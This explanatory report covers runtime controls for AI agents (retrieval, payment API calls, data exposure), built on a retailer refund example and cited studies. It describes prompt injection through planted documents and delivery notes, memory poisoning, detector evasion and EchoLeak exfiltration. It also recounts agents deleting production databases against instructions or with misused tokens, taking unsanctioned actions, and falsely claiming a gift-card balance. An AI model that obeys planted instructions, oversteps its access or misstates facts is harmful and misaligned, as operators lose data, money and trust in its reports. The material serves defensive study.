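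Some attacks continue to affect an agent after the task ends. Agents may save notes to a memory that they search in later sessions, and Xu and colleagues list three attacks that plant records there to influence later searches, plans or actions. Even without a separate memory, a planted instruction could survive in the summary that replaces older context, with no sign that it came from a stranger's delivery note.

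Scanning retrieved text for instructions before admitting it can work very well against familiar attacks. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, a guardrail caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless inputs. At the 2,000 refunds a day assumed earlier, with two retrieval steps each, that would be around 60 false alarms a day if each step counted as one input. However, the attacks in that study had not been adapted to the guardrail. When attackers did adapt to another detector, it missed up to about 96% of the malicious documents. One reason, according to Xu and colleagues, is that many defenses look for text that seems abnormal, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits in with the rest of the collection.

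They also find that research on the stage before retrieval has concentrated on attacks. Of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, 42 involve planting material at that stage, but only four of the 56 defense papers deal mainly with it, for instance by recording where each document came from. Paper counts don't measure risk, but they suggest that a company will find fewer tested tools for controlling what enters its library than for inspecting what is retrieved from it.

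Because the model will sometimes follow planted text, another approach limits what the agent can do afterwards. *AgentCap* (2026) puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. For each call, the agent needs a signed permission that specifies the action, resource, purpose, duration and budget. Rules can also depend on where a call's arguments came from, and can revoke permissions when trust falls. For the refund, a rule could require the destination account to come from the original payment record and never from a document the agent found by searching.

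The paper tests AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two sets of simulated tasks in which tools return text containing planted instructions. It reports fewer successful attacks with every model tested and claims zero only for GPT-5.4. This is encouraging for a control that doesn't need to recognize the malicious text, but standard benchmarks don't show how well a system resists an attacker who has studied its rules. A gateway also can't do much about planted false information that leads to a call within the rules, such as a refund to the right account under a forged policy.

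### What database permissions leave open

The evidence supports the view that retrieval needs no new form of governance to control who may read what, because databases have always checked permissions on every query. Arceo and Narsing ran 90 probes in which a user tried to get the system to reveal another tenant's documents, for example by claiming a different role or asking it to ignore its instructions. Between 62% and 80% of the probes succeeded without a permission check, and none succeeded with one, because the check doesn't depend on the prompt.

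A retailer can write the rule "customers may read only their own orders" once, and the database can apply it to millions of queries that nobody foresaw. This weakens the premise that approval given in advance can't deal with facts that arise later. Enforcing the rule is still execution-time governance, since the database needs the customer's identity and current permissions when the agent searches, but it requires no committee or second model.

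Access permissions don't ensure that an agent retrieves the right text. Liu and colleagues cite a test of 200 queries in which the system never returned an unauthorized result but routed only 63% to 75% of the queries correctly. Similarly, the support agent is allowed to read both versions of the refund policy, but the access rule doesn't determine which one applies.

Access rules do not determine whether retrieved text suits the purpose. An agent may have standing permission to read a customer's entire purchase history because some requests require it, but a refund for one coffee machine requires only one order. Opening the rest breaks no access rule, but it adds personal details to the context, which the agent might later repeat. The principle of least privilege would limit the search to that one order.

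Being allowed to read a document doesn't make its instructions safe to follow. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how an attacker with few privileges can plant instructions in a document with a low security classification, which everyone may read. The agent then acts on them with its own, greater privileges. Planted instructions can be in a document the agent is supposed to open, like the delivery note on the customer's own order.

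The premise that later review comes too late is weaker for retrieval than for an email. Reading the wrong policy changes no record and, if the source is internal, discloses nothing outside the company. The harness can discard the context and start again if it detects the mistake before the agent takes a step with an outside effect, such as paying or writing to the customer. In the refund example, that step may be only two calls away. Deleting only the wrong passage is not enough, because the model's later messages and any summary may already reflect it.

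So the retailer has some choice about where to put its checks. It can easily compare identity and document version before text enters the context, and the comparison gives a definite answer. No scanner can reliably determine at that point whether a passage will mislead the model, so the retailer has to contain that damage at the calls that follow.

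## API calls

An outdated policy or a planted instruction causes harm when the agent acts on it. In the refund example, the agent first acts on it when it calls the payments API. That call involves several decisions, and a check on one can miss a mistake in another.

### The decisions inside one call

The agent picks a tool. The retailer might offer it one tool for refunds, one for store credit and one for sending a replacement machine, and using any of them could be a sensible response to the customer's message. The agent also fills in the arguments, which are the values the tool needs, such as the order number, the amount and the destination account. It decides when to make the call, for instance before or after the vendor's fraud check comes back, and whether to try again if the call fails.

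Even without an attacker, an agent can pick the right tool and still get an argument badly wrong. Some payment systems take amounts in cents and others in euros, so 18000 means €180 in some and €18,000 in others.

Some API calls only read information from another system, while others, called writes, change that system. Some writes are easy to undo, such as changing an order's status, but others, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

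Whether a write is reversible can depend on how the agent reaches the system. At Railway, a cloud hosting company, customers who deleted a storage volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through the API took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog after an agent had deleted a volume that way. A company that tested only the dashboard could have wrongly classed its agent's API deletions as reversible.

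### A refund issued twice

Retries cause trouble even when every argument is right.

1. The harness sends the request to pay €180.
2. The payments system transfers the money.
3. The network loses the reply, so the harness reports a timeout.
4. The model treats the timeout as a failure and requests the payment again.
5. The payments system transfers another €180.

Nothing available to the model or the harness at step 4 shows whether the network lost the request or the reply. Retrying is right if the request was lost, but it costs €180 if only the reply was lost.

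An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending €180 isn't. Engineers usually make payments safe to retry by attaching a key, a unique label for the intended payment. The payments system stores the key with the result, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without sending the money again.

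When an agent's model rewrites a request to retry it, the model may also generate a new idempotency key, and the payments system will then treat the retry as a new payment. The harness should instead build the key from facts that don't change between attempts, such as the order number and the damage claim number. A key based on the order number alone would block a legitimate second refund for another item in the same order.

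Limiting retries is a blunter remedy. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) replayed recorded workflows with injected faults under five sets of rules. Between the loosest set and the strictest, retry amplification (how far retries multiply calls) fell from 3.8 to 1.4, and task success fell from 36% to 7%. The strictest set restricted much more than retries, so the drop in task success can't be attributed to the retry limit alone.

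### A rule on arguments

If the support agent has permission to call the payments API, that permission covers €180 to the right customer and €18,000 to the wrong one. To separate the two, the retailer needs a rule that compares the arguments with its own records. Let *o* be the order, *a* the amount, *k* the destination account and *u* the customer who is logged in. The harness refuses the refund unless

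owner(o) = u ∧ status(o) = damage reported ∧ a ≤ paid(o) − refunded(o) ∧ k = payer(o) ∧ a + today(u) ≤ €500

Here payer(*o*) is the card or account that paid for the order, and today(*u*) is the amount already refunded to the customer that day. Even if all five conditions hold, the January rule sends any refund above €150 to a manager.

| Condition | €180 to the card that paid | €18,000 to another account |
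|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to the customer | True | True |
| Its status is "damage reported" | True | True |
| The amount is at most €180 paid minus €0 refunded | True | False |
| The destination is the card that paid | True | False |
| The day's total stays within €500 | True (€180) | False (€18,000) |
| Result | Hold for a manager, then pay | Refuse |

The daily total is useful when a rule limits only individual payments, though it looks redundant in this case because the price of the machine already caps the refund. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives the example of an agent that has to pay $5,000 under a cap of $1,000 per transaction. The agent makes five transfers of $1,000, and each one passes. A total catches this only if every agent that can pay adds to the same counter.

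The rule covers only what a program can decide from the arguments and the records. It does not establish whether the machine arrived broken or whether the agent read the right version of the refund policy.

### What a check can return

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness in which the model proposes calls and a separate function rules on each one:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

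*T* is the set of tools, *A* the possible arguments, *Σ* the current state of the harness and *P* the policy in force. Kaptein and colleagues use some of these letters for other things. ALLOW runs the call, DENY refuses it and PROMPT refers it to a person. The result is PROMPT for the €180 refund and DENY for the €18,000 one.

The function applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. It denies anything that fails a built-in safety check.
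2. In read-only mode, it denies every write.
3. It denies calls that match a prohibition for the current run.
4. It goes through the company's own rules and returns the outcome of the first one that matches.
5. It does the same with the presets for the agent's current mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it returns PROMPT for tools marked as needing confirmation and ALLOW for the rest.

If the retailer lists "allow refunds" above "deny refunds over €500" among its own rules, the first rule matches, so the €18,000 refund goes out. A registered tool with no rule also runs, unless someone marked it as needing confirmation.

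*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) evaluates rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule allows. This is the safer default for a payments API, but a forgotten rule then stops legitimate work. Whatever the default, wrong rules may well stop legitimate work more often than they permit too much. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing such rules and tests 67 deliberately altered policies. Of these, 22 caused a loss of legitimate work, five permitted too much, and two did both.

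When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message to the model. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This message could help an agent that confused cents with euros correct itself, but an agent following a planted instruction also learns from it which limit to stay under.

An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, adds another outcome, in which the call goes ahead in a reduced form, for example with some fields masked. This suits a lookup, where the harness can return the order without the customer's address. It is a poor fit for payments, because if the harness cut €18,000 to the largest permitted amount, it would send a sum that nobody had proposed.

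### What argument rules achieved in tests

A Progent rule for the refund would look roughly like this:

allow refund when {amount ≤ 180 and payee = original card}, fallback: return a message

Nobody can write such a rule by hand for every task, so a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as results come in. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that *P* allows. If *A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*, the change only narrows the policy and takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. After the order lookup, for example, the policy could narrow from "a refund" to "at most €180 to this card". If a planted delivery note led the model to add another account, the solver would classify the change as an expansion.

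Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks also used to test AgentCap, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks stayed close to its rate without any defense. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the policy updates were expansions.

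Progent was also compared with a filter that removes whole tools the task doesn't seem to need. The filter let more attacks through, and agents using it completed fewer ordinary tasks. Because it ignores the arguments of tool calls, it either takes away a tool the agent needs or leaves that tool fully open to the attacker. This is the most direct evidence available that granting permission for whole tools is too coarse.

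The effect is large partly because the main tests used GPT-4o, an older model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which is more resistant, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the check had fewer attacks to prevent.

The tests assume an honest user, which is a bigger problem for the retailer. That assumption fits a personal assistant, but the retailer's user is the customer, who may be the one trying to obtain €18,000. A policy drafted from her request would reflect what she asked for. Progent lets an organization add fixed rules that override the drafted ones, and the refund rule should be one of them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee then depends on people writing these rules correctly, and that writing them is error-prone.

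### Where the check sits

The retailer could put the same refund rule in four places.

| Place | What a rule there can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Many violations, by making the model less likely to propose them | Any violation the model proposes anyway |
| The agent framework | Forbidden calls made through that framework, judged against the path so far | Calls by other programs that hold the same credential |
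| A gateway in front of the tools | Forbidden calls from every agent whose traffic passes through it | Calls that go around it, and effects missing from a tool's description |
| The called system | Forbidden changes by any caller, judged on current records | Valid requests that are wrong for reasons recorded elsewhere |

Progent can run in the framework or as a proxy, a form of gateway. The framework version takes a few lines of code and also covers the agent's built-in tools. The proxy requires no change to the agent's code, but built-in tools can bypass it. For example, a coding agent with a built-in command line could call an API without going through the proxy.

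A gateway also relies on accurate descriptions of the tools behind it. In one *Agenra* test, a batch tool's registration didn't list all of its effects, and the monitor let through a deletion that the registration had left out.

The system that receives an API call is best placed to check it against its own records. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second language model to check an agent's proposed calls. In one airline task, the agent proposed charging a $192 fare difference to a gift card and said the card held $200. The second model accepted this claim, but the reservation system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. If the airline had relied on the second model alone, the agent's false statement would have been enough to get the payment approved.

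The system that receives an API call often lacks the information needed to tell whether the call breaks company policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes violations that depend on facts scattered across a company's identity systems, metadata and earlier interactions. For example, a retailer's agent may call a payments system that has the card number but no record of whether the fraud check passed. That system may also belong to a bank that won't add the retailer's rules.

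The retailer can avoid this by separating the decision from its enforcement, as the ISACA article recommends. One service collects the facts and decides, and a program directly in front of the payments system enforces the decision. According to the article, many companies can already score risk or classify data, but their workflows continue anyway because nothing in the live path can stop them.

### How reliably agents follow company rules unaided

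Runtime checks on API calls are worth building because models don't always follow the written policy. The usual test of whether they do is τ-bench, a benchmark from Sierra, which makes customer service agents. The agent gets a written company policy and a set of tools, and talks to a simulated customer. In the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, some tasks require the agent to refuse and others require it to make the right change. The agent passes only if the final state of the database is correct and the conversation meets the stated conditions (*PolicyGuide*, 2026).

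Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026). Older airline scores are somewhat suspect, since Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks.

Sierra's newer banking tasks are much harder. The policy is spread over 698 documents, and the average task requires information from 18.6 of them and 9.5 tool calls. At the launch in March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, which reports the independent testing firm's own runs, shows Qwen3.8 Max leading with 51.3%, which still means failing almost half the tasks, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%. These results may not be directly comparable with the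 earlier ones.

Trouble finding the right document explains only part of the failures. Even when Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents at launch, the best result was about 40%. Many models also carried out the expected steps and then added others the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

Whether an agent passes a task doesn't reliably show whether it followed the rules. An agent can fail by doing too little, without breaking any rule. If an agent pays without waiting for the fraud check and turns out to be right about the customer, it leaves the same payment record as an agent that waited.

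In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) examined forbidden writes more closely, using a corrected version of the airline tasks in which the cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, a small older model, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error, so the agent could tell the customer that everything had gone well.

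Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that compare a proposed write with the policy and the current records. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 fresh runs of each task gave almost the same gain. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and at most once in 16 without them. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test. Some of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives with each refused write, and the researchers did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

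Nearly all the improvement came from the check on cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. Of the 42 calls blocked by the check on baggage changes, only two should have been. In the retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, extra checks had no measurable benefit, and a bug in them blocked some valid retries. So a retailer whose payments system already refuses to refund more than the customer paid gains little from adding another check for the same condition.

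### Two deleted databases

The production incidents so far look less like subtle errors of policy than like agents with far too much access.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the development platform Replit. According to his posts, which Fortune (2025) reported, the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without a person's approval. It evidently also had permission to change the live database, and nothing between the agent and the database enforced the freeze. A simple check would refuse every write to production during a freeze.

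The second deletion is better documented because both companies wrote about it. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups with one API call to Railway.

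The agent had found a long-lived access token in a file. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on internet domains and, according to Crane's statement in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), didn't know that it could also delete production volumes. The agent used a general-purpose command-line program to send Railway's API a volumeDelete request with the volume's ID. The API authenticated the token and ran the request, as it would have for any deployment script. It didn't limit the token to staging or require confirmation, and Railway stored the backups on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data and has since extended its 48-hour hold on deletions to those made through the API.

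The request went through the command line, so a framework rule on a tool named "delete volume" would not have matched it. A gateway for registered tools could have missed it too. Railway's API was the only place where the request was certain to arrive in a form a program could recognize as a deletion.

Crane and Lemkin both published text in which the agent admitted fault. A model writes such an explanation afterward, when asked, so it is weak evidence of why the agent made the call. The token's permissions and the request itself are much better evidence of why the call succeeded.

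Tests have produced similar cases of excess access. Bhushan (2026) reports in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. None of these actions required escaping the sandbox.

### Whether narrow permissions and an undo window would be enough

The PocketOS incident supports the view that execution-time governance is unnecessary. A token limited to domain settings would have stopped the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it recoverable. Neither remedy needs a program that compares the agent's proposed action with its task. PocketOS could have decided before the agent ran that a token for domain work should never delete a database.

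The objection is weaker for the refund. A permission narrow enough to be safe would read "at most €180, to this card, for this order", and nobody can issue it until the agent has looked up the order. If the retailer issues such a permission for each refund and a program checks it when the agent makes the API call, the retailer is using execution-time governance.

API calls, like retrieval, provide evidence against the claim that earlier approval can't deal with later facts. The retailer could have written all five conditions of its refund rule months ago. In the Progent experiments, a policy drafted from the user's request alone, and never updated, cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. Updating the policy during the task cut it by only another 1.5 percentage points. A program still had to check every call against the policy, but hardly any new judgment was needed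 during the task.

An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion. A refund sent to the wrong account may go unnoticed until the right customer complains weeks later, and most of the failures that Reddy and colleagues recorded produced no error to alert anyone. The retailer could hold every refund for 48 hours, which customters might accept, but it would still have to compare the payments with the orders during that time. With 2,000 refunds a day, it would need a program to do this, and the program would apply much the same rule as before.

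A rule on arguments is less useful for the email. The harness can compare the recipient's address with the one on the order, but the body is free text, and comparing it with an amount or an account number won't show whether it contains something the customer shouldn't see.

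## Data exposure

A check on data exposure has to consider an email's content and recipient together. The customer may see how much the retailer refunded her, but the courier who collects the broken machine doesn't need to know it.

### Who receives information from an agent

In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found that few state explicitly which form of leakage they protect against. It helps the retailer to list the possible recipients of leaked data.

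| Recipient | How the support agent reaches it | What it might receive by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The refund email | The vendor's fraud score |
| Colleague | A request for a manager's approval | Purchases unrelated to the refund |
| Outside API | A web search or a payment | The customer's name in a search query |
| Model provider | Every query to the model | Anything in the context |
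| Log | The record of each tool call | Account numbers in the arguments |
| Shared memory | Notes saved for later sessions | One customer's details, later used for another |

Unless the retailer runs the model on its own machines, each order record the agent opens also goes to whoever hosts the model. The retailer can address most of this exposure by contract before any agent runs. If the contract doesn't cover card numbers, the harness has to remove them before they enter the model's context.

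Data stored in logs and shared memory may cause harm much later. A note about one customer does no damage until another customer's session retrieves it. A log that copies every tool-call argument accumulates addresses and account numbers, and more employees may have access to the log than to the order database.

A tool call can disclose information even when it only retrieves data, as when an agent searches the web for a customer's name. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that an attacker may be able to observe tool calls, their arguments and their effects. A check that covers only emails and chat replies would miss a disclosure made through a web search.

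In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. An outsider's email could lead Copilot to send internal data out of the company in a web request, without the employee clicking on anything or sending a message. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

### When a disclosure is appropriate

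Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. The same fact can be fine to tell a doctor but wrong to tell an employer. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that describe a flow in this theory: the sender, the recipient, the person the data concerns, the type of data, and the terms on which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

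Suppose the support agent has the customer's full order history in its context and could include it in either of two messages.

| | Refund email | Fraud check |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The retailer | The retailer |
| Recipient | The customer | The vendor |
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Type of information | Past orders | Past orders |
| Terms | She gave the data to buy goods | The contract covers fraud detection |

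Suppose a customer asks about a coffee machine, and an agent drafts an email reply that also lists everything she has bought. The email would pass a permission check, since she is allowed to see her own orders. But she didn't ask for the list, and it could embarrass her if she shares the inbox with her family. The agent should leave it out.

The fraud check needs only part of the customer's order history. The number of refunds she has claimed this year helps show whether the claim is honest, and the contract presumably covers it. The titles of the books she bought are in the same record but are irrelevant to the check. A rule that lets the vendor see order histories would expose both.

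Contextual integrity doesn't supply the norms, so someone at the retailer still has to decide which fields a fraud check needs. It also concerns personal data, but companies have other information to protect. Bodea and colleagues distinguish private information, such as a medical history, from confidential information, such as plans for an internal project. The score at which the retailer refuses a refund is confidential because a fraudster could exploit it, even though it isn't about any particular person.

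### How often agents overshare at work

Most earlier benchmarks of this kind tested personal assistants. *CI-Work*, mostly by researchers at Microsoft, tests agents in simulated offices. Its 125 scenarios are divided equally among messages to superiors, subordinates, peers, other parts of the organization and outside parties. In each one, the agent has to find material in emails, chats and meeting notes, then write the message. By default, the items it can find include four that the message needs and four that would breach a norm if shared with the recipient. A second model judges which items the agent disclosed.

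| Model | Cases in which it disclosed at least one sensitive item | Essential items it conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of the nine models tested, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Models that conveyed more of the essential information tended to leak more.

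Telling the agent to be careful helped only a little. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also cut the share of essential items the agent conveyed from 93% to 81%. When asked to reason about the roles of sender and recipient, the agent had a similar violation rate, 22.1%, and conveyed slightly more of the essential items, 85%. When the user listed relevant sources without filtering out the sensitive ones, as a busy employee might, violations nearly doubled.

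The scenarios are synthetic, and the judging model agreed with human labels only 83% to 91% of the time. None of the nine models tested is among today's leading ones. Newer models may do better, but probably not because of size alone, since the larger of the three GPT-4.1 versions leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that smaller models leaked less partly because they overlooked sensitive details in long documents. The benchmark scores only the agent's final action, so it doesn't count anything disclosed in earlier search queries.

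The models generally disclosed sensitive information less often to outsiders than to colleagues. GPT-5 did so in 16.7% of messages to outsiders and 41.7% of messages to peers. Each figure is based on about 25 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a company that monitors only its external messages would probably miss many violations.

### One message to two recipients

Suppose the support agent sends one email to the customer and copies the courier who will collect the broken machine. The customer and the courier are allowed to see different information.

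| Item in the agent's context | Customer may see it | Courier may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number and collection date | Yes | Yes |
| Collection address | Yes | Yes |
| The €180 refund and the card it went to | Yes | No |
| Past orders | Yes | No |
| The vendor's fraud score | No | No |

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose participant-aware access control, under which an output may draw only on content that every recipient may see. If *S(d)* is the set of people who may read item *d*, and *R* is the set of recipients, the agent may use items *d₁* to *dₙ* only if

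R ⊆ S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ … ∩ S(dₙ)

The joint email may therefore contain the order number, the collection date and the address. To tell the customer about her €180, the agent has to send her a separate email. The rule would also let that email list her past orders, because it only checks whether she may see them. The retailer still needs a contextual rule to keep out information the message doesn't need.

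Bhatt and colleagues apply the test before the material reaches the model. Filtering the finished text is weaker because a model can paraphrase a secret or disguise it in an innocent-looking sentence, and a typical filter has no information about what the recipient is allowed to see. A person who reviews the draft can also miss a disguised secret. When some content fails the test, Bhatt and colleagues propose asking the user for explicit consent if she reviews the draft, and excluding the content if the agent sends messages by itself.

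This complicates the refund, because the support agent needs the fraud score to decide whether to pay. The retailer could use a second model call to write the email, with only the permitted items in its context. It would also have to work out what customers may see, since customers don't appear in the access lists of its internal files. A rule such as "the customer's own orders and any published policy" would cover most requests.

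Microsoft has implemented part of the proposal in Copilot Tuning, which limits who may use a model trained on company documents. Bhatt and colleagues argue for applying the rule to messages written from retrieved documents, but they report no test of how much useful content it would exclude.

### Carrying labels from entry to exit

Information-flow control lets an agent read data that a recipient is not allowed to see, then tracks what the agent does with it. For example, an agent might have read both the collection details and the fraud score.

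1. **Entry.** The harness labels each item with its permitted readers. The collection details get {customer, courier, staff} and the fraud score gets {staff}.
2. **Each operation.** When the model writes a draft, the harness gives the draft the strictest label consistent with everything the model read. It takes the readers common to both items, which leaves {staff}.
3. **Exit.** When the agent proposes to send the draft, the harness compares the recipients with the label. The customer isn't on it, so the harness blocks the email.

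The final comparison uses the same formula as participant-aware access control, but it happens at the exit.

The harness blocks the email even if the draft never mentions the score. Nobody can yet trace precisely which parts of a context shaped a model's answer, so it is safest to assume they all did.

Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source. With both kinds of label, the harness can refuse to take a consequential action if untrusted text, such as a customer's delivery note, may have influenced the choice. It can also refuse to send data to anyone who isn't a permitted reader. Restricting recipients doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits what data an attacker can obtain through it.

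### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee, and their cost

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces unnecessary blocking by hiding data from the model. If a tool's result would tighten the context's label, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool. To get information about the contents, it can query a second model, which has no tools and may be limited to a fixed output format. The support agent could thus check whether the fraud score is below the retailer's limit without reading the score. The company's policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text, because it carries little information.

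If the labels and the policy are correct, FIDES guarantees that protected data doesn't flow directly to a recipient who isn't allowed to receive it. It doesn't cover what someone can infer from the agent's behavior. For example, if the retailer requests fraud checks only for customers it doubts, the vendor can infer that doubt from the request alone. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that covers such inferences, but it would essentially forbid calls with publicly visible effects once the agent has read anything secret.

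The FIDES tests used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks also used to test Progent and AgentCap. The figures are the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column is a simple average of the other four.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
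| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misclassified. So the checks provide the security, and hiding data in variables recovers some of the usefulness that the checks take away. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average advantage over the basic agent with checks roughly doubled, to 16 points.

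These results are less informative about secrets like the fraud score. In the tests, FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) goes further in separating instructions from data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program that fixes the possible steps. Another model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. As the program runs, an interpreter records where each value came from and checks the company's policy before every tool call.

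CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add a step to the program. The data can still influence which existing branch the program takes and alter the text the second model produces. In the refund, a planted delivery note couldn't cause an extra email to a stranger, but it could change the wording of the planned one. A policy on the email's recipients and sources has to catch any secret that ends up in its text.

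Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance with CaMeL as comparable to performance without it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw is a competing system, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL to run the comparison, so 29 may be too low, but it is still hard to reconcile with "comparable" performance.

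CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that untrusted text could pass from one protected agent to the next as if it were a trusted instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no policy on what data a tool may receive, so the results measure protection against hijacking, not against ordinary oversharing. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

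### When labels spread until nothing can leave

A conservative label can only become stricter. After the support agent reads the fraud score, everything it writes is labelled staff-only, even "Thank you for your message". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Once every item has every restriction, the labels no longer distinguish one item from another.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce the share of tool calls that count as sensitive. They simulated thousands of tasks without using a language model. Once a simulated agent touched sensitive data, all its later tool calls counted as sensitive.

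Direct connections between agents reduced the spread, because messages didn't pick up labels from intermediaries. In tasks where four of 20 calls were sensitive, the common design in which one coordinator relays everything made about five percentage points more calls sensitive than ideal routing did. Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread too. For instance, the retailer could confine the fraud score to an agent that never writes to customers.

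Even ideal routing left many calls with sensitive labels, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need declassification, the controlled release of restricted information. The simulation has no way to loosen a label, so it can't show how well declassification would work.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name as a way to recover from blocks by combining isolation with declassification. An agent can open a temporary branch of its work, read restricted or untrusted material there, and discard the branch afterwards. The branch may return its findings in a form that the agent fixed in advance, such as a number within limits or a choice from a list. If a later call still fails its check, the harness lists possible remedies. One is approval from a person or a program, which applies only to that exact call.

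Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on a public set of attacks and on 20 corporate workflows of their own. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On the corporate workflows, agents with APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks, depending on the model. Agents with permissive policies completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. One model's completion rate fell to 56.5% without the branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies.

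That is a much smaller penalty than FIDES or CaMeL showed on AgentDojo, but the tests are different. APPA also did better than two versions of FIDES on the corporate workflows, but the FIDES policies lacked several rules the tasks required. The 20 workflows were each run many times, so the results cover fewer situations than the number of runs suggests. Discarding a branch removes what the agent read there but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

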